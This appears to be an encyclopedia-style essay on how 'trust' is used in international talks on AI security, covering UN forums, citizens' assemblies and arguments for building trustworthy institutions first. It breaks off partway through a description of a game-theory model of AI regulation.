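# Trust and public confidence in international discussions of AI security

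## What trust means in international talks on AI security

In international talks on AI security, governments, scientists, companies and campaign groups discuss the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to international peace and security. These include military use, cyberattacks, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and loss of human control over AI systems. The talks take place in United Nations bodies, at summits hosted by governments, and at research conferences. Almost none of these forums can make binding rules, so their results depend on whether others choose to believe a report or keep a pledge. Speakers at all of them appeal to trust.

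Participants in international talks on AI security use the word "trust" to mean different things. A minister who complains of a lack of trust may mean that citizens doubt the government, that a rival state may be cheating, or that patients will not accept a diagnosis from a machine. A measure that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Definitions

Trust is the willingness to rely on another party whose conduct one cannot fully check or control. Passengers trust an airline in this sense, and a government trusts the other parties to a treaty when it signs without any means of policing them. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify this trust. Trust is often misplaced or wrongly withheld, as when people trust a fraud or distrust an inspectorate that does its job well. Calibrated trust rises and falls with evidence of trustworthiness,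 so it drops after a failure and recovers after a clean audit. More trust is not always better, since a campaign that raised trust in an incompetent regulator would leave people worse off.

Public confidence means the public's trust in the people and bodies that govern AI. Researchers usually measure it with surveys, which record what people say about an institution and only indirectly show whether they would rely on it.

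Legitimacy can mean an institution's right to govern (the normative sense) or people's belief that it has that right (the empirical sense), and diplomats use the word for both. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a meeting of ambassadors and experts in New York. Participants agreed that the UN's universality and legitimacy give it a special responsibility for AI, which is a claim about legitimacy in the normative sense. They also expected the design of the new UN processes to determine how legitimate and credible those processes are. This could mean that a fair procedure confers a right to be heard, or only that it persuades people, and evidence that it persuades people would not settle whether it confers that right.

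Two more terms come from arms control. A confidence-building measure is a step states take to make their conduct more predictable to each other, such as exchanging data or giving notice of a military exercise. The term refers to confidence between states, not public confidence. Verification means using inspection, monitoring or technical means to check whether a party is keeping an agreement.

### The forums

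The phrase "governance panel" can refer to a standing group of appointed experts or to a panel discussion at a conference. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel) is a standing group. UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* describes its task as assessing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and giving early warning of threats. A panel discussion has no task after it ends, as with one in Geneva on 7 July 2026, where a moderator gave five speakers three minutes each for their opening answers. One of the five was a member of the UN scientific panel. She spoke with her own authority and that of a report she had helped to write, but nobody had given the discussion a mandate.

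That discussion formed part of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new annual meeting on the subject. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has one vote, created the Dialogue and the scientific panel together by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Military AI is discussed separately, and the Assembly took it up only in 2024. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* traces the earlier discussions to groups of states outside the UN. One such group meets at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject from those summits to the General Assembly, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*.

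| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel (created 2025) | 40 experts from all UN regions, serving in a personal capacity | Publishes assessments of the evidence; sets no policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027) | All UN member states, with companies, civil society and academics | Nothing binding; the co-chairs publish a summary |
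| General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI (December 2024) | Member states vote | Makes recommendations; asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views |
| General Assembly resolution 80/58 on military AI (December 2025) | Member states vote; the three-day exchange that followed was also open to international bodies, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry | Makes recommendations; the exchange yields a factual summary for the Assembly's disarmament committee |
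| Conferences on AI, security and ethics of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute (2025, 2026) | Diplomats, officials, researchers, companies, civil society; military experts too in 2025 | Nothing; they share research and ideas |
| REAIM summits on military AI (since 2023) | Governments, armed forces, companies, researchers | Non-binding texts that states may endorse |
| AI summits, from Bletchley (2023) to India (February 2026) | Governments, company heads, researchers and civil society, on the host's invitation | Voluntary declarations and pledges |

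Agreement has not come easily even on non-binding texts. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, led by the United States, without a vote. The United States also voted for a resolution on military AI later that year but then opposed the follow-up, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour of the follow-up and five against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The exchange it set up took place in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described proposals ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to simple exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding, the United States did not attend, and the participants agreed on little except that further talks would be useful.

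Talks on civilian AI have run into trouble too. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Several of the objections reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) concerned procedure rather than confidence in the UN. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Ireland complained on behalf of the European Union that the draft pre-empted a separate UN process.

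The line between the military and civilian tracks is awkward for anyone concerned with security. Resolution 79/239 explicitly excludes civilian AI, while the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Global Dialogue that its subject was civilian AI only. He added that the technology crosses that line, since the same models and chips are now used on battlefields. A government worried that a rival's hackers will use a commercial model to attack its power grid has a problem that spans both tracks.

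### The stakeholders

States want at least two things from trust: some assurance about each other's conduct, and their own citizens' willingness to accept and use AI. Many also want a share of the technology before anything else. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the Global Dialogue, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. UN officials need governments to accept the UN as the place for these talks, so they stress that it is open to every country.

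*Scientists* want people to believe evidence, and worry about who produces it. The member of the UN scientific panel who spoke on 7 July said that the lack of a common body of evidence from outside the AI companies undermines public trust. *Companies* want customers, and those that operate across borders also want compatible rules. A speaker from Infosys, the Indian technology firm, explained that "transparency" means having a model whose workings can be explained under one standard, but keeping logs and other evidence under the EU's AI law, so a firm that satisfies one does not automatically satisfy the other.

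*Armed forces* care about reliability. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces a text on military AI that permits the use of autonomous lethal weapons only with high confidence that they will perform as intended. *Civil society groups* tend to ask for limits on power more than for trust. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* outlines a joint report on the Dialogue in which they sought human-rights impact assessments and bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that applies lethal force.

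Delegates hear what the public wants mostly at second hand, when one of them cites a survey. The United Nations' 2026 page for the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says the organisers invited written input beforehand from governments, academia, companies, engineers and civil society, but it does not list ordinary citizens as a group. A participant writing in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1* described a closed meeting for delegates whom the organisers had reviewed in advance. One of the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said in remarks published by IT-Online that an open and participatory process had built the Dialogue's credibility. Both descriptions can be accurate. The process was open to organisations with the staff to write submissions and travel to Geneva, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*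 counts more than a thousand of them there, but this falls some way short of public participation.

Many governments are also missing. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, so at least thirty member states sent nobody, though Guterres spoke there of 193 nations stepping through the door together. A session co-chair from Costa Rica cited the UN scientific panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Money is one reason. Zambia abstained in the November 2026 vote because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to participate properly in the second Dialogue. The absence of wealthy countries has different causes and probably matters more for security. The United States, home to about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, sent a White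 House adviser to the Dialogue and no one to the June exchange on military AI.

### Three relations of trust

Stakeholders in international talks on AI security use "trust" to describe three different relationships. The first is *the public's trust in an institution*, as when citizens trust a regulator, a government or a UN body to govern AI competently and in their interest. The second is *trust between states*, in which each state is both truster and trusted and has reasons to hide what it is doing. The third is *a user's trust in an AI system*, where the user may be a patient, a bank or an artillery officer.

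The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcribes a morning session of the Global Dialogue in which three kinds of trust came up. The adviser from the United Arab Emirates called trust between partner nations a precondition for any shared framework. Latvia's delegate reported that trust in AI was falling despite its benefits. The member of the scientific panel spoke of public trust and the accountability of companies. The speakers did not contradict one another, but they may not have been discussing the same subject.

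Evidence of trustworthiness also depends on who or what is being trusted. For a medical AI system, it might be the error rate on new patients. For an institution, it might be a record of independent decisions, including some that its funders disliked. A rival government offers neither kind of evidence, and its past conduct may be a poor guide to what it will do when more is at stake, which is why arms-control negotiators have put so much work into inspection.

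The relations do affect each other. Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026) reports that Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador, argued at the India summit that a catastrophic AI failure could further erode public trust in institutions. On her account, harm done by a system also reduces trust in the bodies that should have prevented it. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, López's fellow co-chair, said that AI in the wrong hands could be used deliberately to erode trust in governments. Both speakers make testable claims about cause and effect. This differs from drawing a conclusion about one relation from another without giving a cause that connects them.

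### How speakers move between them

The most common official phrase is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, in which "trustworthy" describes the system but doesn't specify who is supposed to trust it. The phrase was the theme of the UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, hoped the dialogue behind the resolution would serve as a model for talks on peace and security and on military AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That would make agreement about the qualities of a product a model for relations between armed states.

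Nine months later the formula did enter a military text, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The resolution defines responsible military use as including "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that complies with international law. The word "trust" appears nowhere else in the resolution in any form. The text mentions arms races, miscalculation and escalation, dangers that usually go with distrust between states, but it does not present them as a matter of trust or propose confidence-building measures by name. The omission is important because in military affairs, trust in a system can conflict with trust between states. For example, a targeting system that its own officers can rely on completely may alarm a neighbouring country more than one that often fails.

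International statements sometimes apply the language of trust to the governance of AI rather than to AI itself. In July 2025, the co-chairs of a governance meeting at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, published a statement on "Inclusive, Trusted, and Innovative AI Governance". The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) calls the governance "trusted", whereas the UN formula calls the AI "trustworthy". The two words also differ in meaning, since an institution can become trusted through good publicity alone.

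Mathias Cormann, Secretary-General of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), used "trust" in two senses at the India summit. A moderator asked him what the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy states that drew up an early set of AI principles, had learned from building consensus. "Trust is built through inclusion and on the basis of objective evidence", he answered, in the transcript of Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He then spoke of bringing governments, companies, civil society and technical experts together, so the trust here was among participants in the discussions. A few sentences later he turned to the public's trust in AI products, saying that everyone shares an interest in trustworthy systems because without public trust even powerful AI tools will struggle to gain broad adoption.

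Cormann may well be right on each point. He supported the first by noting that 50 countries adhere to the OECD principles, and that 25 organisations in nine countries have reported on how they manage AI risks under a code of conduct that began in the G7. Those figures suggest that inclusion can lead governments and companies to cooperate. But they don't measure public opinion, and most people have never heard of the code. To conclude that trust among participants leads to public trust, one would have to show that citizens learn who was included and what evidence was used, and that they care.

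Latvia's delegate said that trust in AI was falling and that seven in ten people worldwide want stricter regulation, and called this a strong mandate for governments to ensure that AI can be trusted. The survey finding supports some kind of action, but people who distrust AI may not trust governments to regulate it, and may trust an international body even less. Some may want strict rules because they expect officials to be lax.

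In sessions about business, trust usually means willingness to use a product. Participants at the New York ambassadors' meeting called it "an enabler of adoption". Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026) reports a similar view from Trevor Hughes, who moderated a panel on trust and growth at the India summit. Hughes said that in 1891 President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so afraid of the new electric lights in the White House that they had an electrician work the switches, and concluded that people will not use what they do not trust. He also observed that the summits had gone from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in India, while about half the banners in the exhibition halls mentioned trust, safety or privacy. Treating trust as willingness to use a product fits household electricity well enough, but it is less useful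 for security, where the danger may come from people who trust a system readily and use it to attack someone else.

Guterres came nearest to the idea of calibrated trust. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he warned of a growing temptation to rely on AI output without looking at it closely. He then argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned people's trust because governments held the makers to account. On this view, trust in a technology follows accountability, which someone must be able to enforce. Inside a country, a regulator with legal powers does this. None of the forums in the table has such powers, and Guterres's call for "standards worthy of global trust" leaves open who would check that a company or a foreign ministry had met them.

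### The dispute

Hardly anyone in these talks argues against trust, but participants disagree about what should come first, especially whether public trust or institutional design should drive choices about governing AI. Those who give priority to public confidence argue that governments should be guided by what their citizens will accept and support, because rules without that support lack a mandate and will not last. Those who start from institutions would first build competent, independent and accountable bodies, and expect the public to trust them because of their conduct. Others put trust between governments first, because they think no institution can do much about AI security while the most powerful states will not talk frankly or believe each other's assurances. Advocates of verification want states to agree to terms they can check, so that an agreement can hold even between governments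 that do not trust each other.

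## The case for letting public confidence guide governance

The claim that public confidence should guide AI governance has a modest and a strong version. The modest version is that governments should avoid arrangements the public will not accept. The strong version is that the public's view should settle who governs AI and how much risk to run, even when experts would choose differently. Supporters make four arguments, based on consent, compliance, durability and knowledge. They often treat these as one argument, but the four rest on different premises and fail under different conditions.

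### Four arguments

The argument from *consent* starts from the moral premise that people who bear a serious risk created by others are entitled to a say in whether to run it. It adds the factual premise that releasing a model that helps hackers, or putting AI into a missile-warning system, exposes nearly everyone, while a small number of company heads and officials make such decisions. If both premises hold, those few have no right to decide alone. Because the argument concerns normative legitimacy, it would still hold even if public involvement made policy slightly worse.

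Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for the benefits of AI. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. The organisations that launched a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance in Paris in February 2025 go further in Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*. They want the debates to include everyone AI affects, which must by now be most of the world.

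People may already consent through the governments they elect, but this works better within a country than between countries. When G7 leaders met technology executives in June 2026, people in Zambia, who might be harmed by a badly governed model, had voted for none of them. Tanner and colleagues report that a new AI for Good Global Commission makes this pairing of chief executives and heads of state permanent. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, also disliked the G7 meeting. But *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes independent, openly published science as the remedy. People can therefore reject decisions made among leaders and companies without wanting the public to decide instead.

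A more practical argument concerns *compliance*. Rules on AI need the cooperation of people who could evade them or refuse to pay for the inspectors, and people cooperate more readily with bodies they accept. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, argue in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that even a technically sound regime may meet resistance if people want oversight but distrust the institutions offering it. Despite the title, their reasons are mostly about what works. They cite older research that links trust in institutions to the acceptance of new technologies, and they mostly use "legitimacy" in the empirical sense.

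How much public confidence matters for AI security depends on who has to comply. An international limit on training the largest models would bind a handful of companies, and most people could not break it. Wider cooperation matters more where anyone can download a model and misuse it. Companies also depend on their staff, and a company would probably struggle to break a rule in secret if many of its own engineers thought the rule was right. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the American government to back an international slowdown.

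Another argument is that public confidence makes agreements more *durable*. Agreements on AI have to outlast the governments that sign them, and a new government can drop a commitment at little political risk if few voters know or care about it. Sargent and colleagues say that public acceptance has often been crucial to whether technology regulation works in the long run. Scott (2025), in *Bridging public trust in AI*, compares AI systems developed in isolation to infrastructure that engineers build without asking the community and then fail to maintain. The United States changed its vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025, which shows how fast a government can drop a commitment. The change is weaker evidence that public support would have saved the commitment, since it came with a new president and few voters are likely to have had a view on the resolution.

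The last argument, from *knowledge*, does not depend on trust. People who live with a system notice harms that its designers and regulators miss, but they rarely sit on expert bodies. Scott gives the example of a chatbot that New York City launched without enough planning, testing or contact with users. It gave wrong legal and health advice, failed people who did not speak English, and increased demand for human help. Brief consultation with the intended users might have revealed much of this. *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (University of Sheffield, 2026) describes Susan Oman's finding that the evidence reaching policymakers about people's views under-represents those whom AI harms most.

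The argument that the public has knowledge experts lack applies to fewer questions in security. Members of the public have no special insight into whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But they know what it is like to be targeted by online fraud, and they are the authority on how much risk they would tolerate, which can't be settled by technical expertise.

### How public views could enter the talks

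A delegate can bring public opinion into a negotiation most quickly by quoting a poll, as Latvia's delegate did in Geneva. A good poll covers the whole population, but people answer it in seconds, often about things they have not considered before. Polls therefore give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

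An *open consultation* lets people raise matters that no pollster thought of. The Global Dialogue held one before its first session, and Tim Davies replied for Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The questionnaire, reproduced in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), asked respondents to choose priorities for action by "your entity", so the organisers evidently expected to hear from organisations. Consultations also attract people who already care about the subject and have time to write.

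A *citizens' assembly* is meant to produce answers that are both representative and considered. The organisers draw members by lot and adjust the odds so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and sometimes politics. Members hear from and question experts, discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. A *deliberative poll* involves more people, usually for a shorter time, and measures their individual opinions before and after the discussion. Participants do not have to agree on a text.

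Both methods can work across borders, given interpreters or a suitable online platform. The blog post *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that the EU institutions have completed ten citizens' panels with about 2,000 randomly selected people in total. Davies describes a Global Citizens' Assembly that convened 100 people on climate policy for the COP30 conference in 2025 and gave them more than 40 hours of learning. Global efforts on AI are still mostly at the planning stage. Democracy Without Borders reported that the coalition launched in Paris hoped to involve 10,000 people from over 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, but in May 2026 Davies still described this as a plan. A global assembly on AI had reached the stage of a fundraising plan, according to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*.

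Recommendations also need a way into the official meeting. Davies and colleagues (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, propose "docking points", places in the official process that would receive the results of public deliberation. Together with Davies's consultation response, the proposal runs roughly as follows:

1. The UN scientific panel reports on what is known, and not known, about public attitudes.
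2. The Global Dialogue names questions that need wider public discussion and invites assemblies around the world to take them up.
3. The assemblies report before the next session, in time to affect its agenda, and their representatives get speaking slots.
4. The organisers track what became of the recommendations and tell the participants.
5. Affected communities help to check whether governments and companies have kept any commitments they made.

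Little of this existed at the first Dialogue in July 2026. The campaigners held side events, including a breakfast, and had a stand at the neighbouring AI for Good summit. There they showed a collection of more than 80 participatory exercises on AI from the previous five years, which had involved over 200,000 people. Later that month the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue on its website, Citizens' Track on AI.

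### Three exercises on AI

In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in unusual detail how participants were selected. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of these by weighted lottery. The volunteers were somewhat better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, and the weighting corrected part of this imbalance.

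Members spent the first weekend learning about AI from experts and politicians and identifying issues. On the second weekend, they narrowed the issues to five and drafted 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. On security, they wanted a federal task force against cybercrime, and in the preamble they called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. Almost everything they asked for concerned Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center described the results as a working basis for later debate, and no public body had committed to acting on them.

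In the same month, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online deliberative poll on AI agents, software that plans and acts for its user. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. Six companies collaborated, including Meta and Microsoft, and academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but they became more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an action became final. The lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes executives who welcomed the exercise, but it names no product or policy that changed as a result.

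A simpler exercise seems to have had more effect. In 2025 the UK's Department for Education commissioned a dialogue on generative AI in schools, in which teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their own classrooms. More than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks, and they stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies says that this led to changes in the government's standards for such tools. Davies's organisation worked on the project, but the claim is plausible because the department that commissioned the dialogue could also change the standards. The Swiss assembly had no particular body to report to. Even an assembly fully coordinated with the Global Dialogue would deliver its recommendations to a meeting that cannot make decisions, so governments would still have to take them up elsewhere.

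### Objections and replies

*Public opinion on AI is based on little information.* When Sargent and colleagues asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above", which the researchers interpreted mainly as a lack of opinion. If people have not made up their minds, governments may have little to follow. Supporters reply that assemblies are meant to address this problem, and the Stanford participants did get beyond general caution to conditions that a regulator could use.

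The reply defends some of the four arguments better than others. An informed sample can tell governments about overlooked harms, and can arguably speak for people who have not had time to study the subject. Compliance and durability, however, depend on millions of people who did not attend. Forty Swiss residents may accept a federal AI office for reasons their neighbours have never heard. Whether those neighbours trust the office more because an assembly proposed it is a separate empirical question. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism of research on temporary assemblies, and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together instead.

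*Confidence can be manufactured.* The India summit recorded 600,000 participants, a figure that a host could easily present as popular backing. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the same summit as a case of corporate capture, with civil society groups shut out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that, across the summit series, governments increasingly invite such groups to speak but exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions.

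Assemblies are open to the same suspicion. The Swiss participants reported a more favourable view of AI after four days at an AI research centre, where the centre's own professor gave the introductory talk. They also rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may well have learned things that justified the change, but the rating doesn't show whether they did, because participants would probably also give high marks to an organiser who had skilfully persuaded them. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes Landemore's suggestion of using the AI companies' own models to consult their users, about a billion people in some cases. That would reach far more people than any assembly, but the companies whose conduct is in question would own the channel.

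Supporters can point to safeguards. Random selection makes it harder for an interest group to fill a consultation with its own people, and outsiders can vet the briefings, as they did at Stanford. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) offers a framework for grading how democratic a decision process is, which would help expose consultations held for show. These are good answers, but they weaken the strong version of the view. If confidence deserves weight only when a sound process produced it, somebody has to judge the process, and public confidence is no longer the only guide.

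*There are many publics.* A 100-seat lottery over the world's population would give about 35 seats to India and China together, and none to most of the UN's 193 member states. Before the Paris summit, when proposals for a single global assembly were circulating, DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argued for local and regional engagement. Davies proposes connecting many local assemblies through common questions and sending upwards only what needs a global decision. At a workshop recorded in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), some practitioners disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude refugees and immigrants, and others warned that public engagement may reach only people with time and money to spare.

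The lack of free debate in many countries is a harder problem, especially for the boldest proposal in this field, Landemore and Tang's global citizens' assembly. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, and each is tempted to leave for a hare once it doubts the others. China and the United States might likewise both prefer a shared slowdown and still race, each fearing that the other will. On this account, they need assurance, which takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Landemore and Tang propose the assembly, which would be independent of companies and governments, as that witness. But Washington would have to believe that the Chinese members could speak freely about their own government, and Beijing might be just as suspicious of whoever organised the event. Hearing from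 people in unfree countries, even imperfectly, is still better than hearing only from their delegations, but it helps much more with consent than with reassuring a rival.

*Security talks need secrecy and speed.* Negotiators cannot publish the weaknesses in their own systems or what their spies know about a rival's, and a cyberattack may require a response within hours. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. An assembly would need very little classified information to discuss, for instance, whether armed forces may ever let AI choose a target without human approval.

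The later review is more difficult because the members must either see secret material or depend on a summary from the officials whose conduct they are judging. Some parliaments let small committees see classified papers. Organisers could vet an assembly's members for similar access, though vetting would probably exclude some of the people the lottery was supposed to bring in.

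## The case for building trustworthy institutions first

If public confidence deserves weight only when a sound process has produced it, governments might do better to work on the process and let confidence follow. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the best-known argument for this order in *How to trust intelligently* (2013). O'Neill calls having more trust in society "a stupid aim" and argues that sensible people want to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and to mistrust those who are not. *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* gives an example from a talk by O'Neill, who said that the people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust.

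Starting with trustworthiness is also practical. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, points out that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may not even be able to make themselves trust someone without evidence. An institution controls only its own conduct and the evidence it gives of that conduct, so it should work on those. The weakest premise in this argument is that people will notice good conduct and respond to it with trust.

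### Against maximising trust

Madalina Busuioc of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Martino Maggetti of the University of Lausanne apply a similar argument to AI. Their *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust* criticizes studies of citizens' attitudes for offering many ways to raise trust in AI, often without regard to whether the systems deserve it. The usual measure of success is whether people accept and use the technology. In *Worthy of Trust?*, the outline of a conference panel, Maggetti and Busuioc (2025) called the likely result "manufactured trust", meaning trust that exceeds the quality of the system. They published an article with the same title in *Perspectives on Public Management and Governance* in 2026. They want citizens and officials to stay vigilant, but they do not recommend blanket distrust, which can make public services less effective and less legitimate.

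OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* recommends studying public perceptions so that administrations can anticipate resistance and protect the benefits of adopting AI. This is sensible if the system works, but if it does not, the resistance is useful and the same advice would help officials overcome it.

Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sorts the possibilities into four. The scheme concerns people's trust in AI systems, but it fits institutions as well. Here it is applied to an imaginary international body that tests new AI models to see whether they could help someone attack a power grid:

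| | The body is trustworthy | The body is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments trust it** | They act on sound warnings | They treat dangerous models as safe and stop looking |
| **Governments distrust it** | They ignore sound warnings | They check for themselves |

A survey that finds high trust in an institution doesn't show whether the institution is trustworthy. Maggetti sees trusting something untrustworthy as the dangerous error, and distrusting something trustworthy as mainly a lost opportunity. That view of distrust seems too mild for AI security, since ignoring a correct warning about an attack on a power grid could do as much harm as believing a false reassurance. The aim in either case is what Maggetti calls "watchful trust", in which people rely on an institution and keep checking it.

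A more hostile criticism is that talk of trustworthy AI gets people to accept weak rules. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that good design alone should not persuade the people a system affects to trust it, because its operators may be working against them. An obvious example is an accurate face-recognition system used by a secret police force.

Because the term "trustworthy AI" is vague, a government can also pick a meaning that it already satisfies. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute directors at George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on what the term means and traces the disagreement to four worldviews. If a law counts a system as trustworthy when the regulator finds its risks acceptable, every approved system is trustworthy by definition. Citizens who still object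 then appear to have misunderstood, when they may just accept less risk than the regulator does.

*Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) observes that the EU's AI Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. O'Neill's supporters might welcome that, because a law cannot order people to trust. The UN resolution on military AI is more open to the criticism, because a government could describe a targeting system as "trustworthy" in the resolution's sense without letting any outsider examine it. None of these works shows that a particular public accepted a weak rule because of such language, so the size of this risk is unknown.

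### Organised distrust

Designers can build distrust into an institution instead of asking people to trust it. They assume that people and machines will sometimes fail or cheat, and arrange for others to catch them. Maggetti takes up this idea of "institutionalised distrust", which borrows from the democratic tradition of checks and balances. Outside auditors would examine the testing body's work, and a company or state that disputed a finding could appeal to different people. Disclosure rules would give critics access to the evidence. A second body with different methods and funders could help reveal the first one's errors.

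Maggetti illustrates the idea with a false alarm from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report, partly because five missiles were implausibly few for an attack and radar had not confirmed them. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Maggetti concludes that no single sensor should be able to trigger an attack warning, that warning systems should display their uncertainty, and that officers should have a minimum time to think that nobody can shorten during a crisis. The general rule is to give the final say to whoever guards best against the worse error. In a nuclear reactor, that error is failing to act, so Maggetti would require two independent officials to disable the automatic shutdown, and doing so would alert the regulator at once.

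Maggetti's evidence is a set of thought experiments about what an AI would have done in Petrov's place and at Chernobyl, which clarify the rule more than they support it. Maggetti also admits that nobody has shown such a system is feasible, and that it may be too complex to keep up with the technology.

Checks can also backfire. The Gresham College lecture says that much recent audit has produced mistrust. It links audit to trust only because good audit can show who is trustworthy, and so give people reasons to grant or refuse trust. In Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*, the philosopher warns that metrics create perverse incentives. A testing body judged by the number of its reports would presumably write many short ones.

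### A game of users, developers and regulators

Checking costs money, so regulators need a reason to keep doing it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024; final journal version January 2026) models this problem as an evolutionary game, in which the members of each group copy those who are doing better and occasionally try something else at random. The players therefore don't have to be fully rational or well informed.

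Each round brings together one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or stays away. The developer either follows the safety rules or cuts corners, and the regulator either enforces the rules or does not. In the simulations where enforcement is cheap, the payoffs are as follows:

- A *user* who adopts a safe system gains 4. An unsafe system is worth 4 multiplied by a risk factor, which is never above 1 and is negative if the system does more harm than good. Staying away is worth 0.
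- A *developer* earns 4 when the user adopts. Making the system safe costs 0.5, and an enforcing regulator fines a developer who cuts corners 1.5.
- A *regulator* receives 4 in funding when the user adopts. Enforcement costs 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5.

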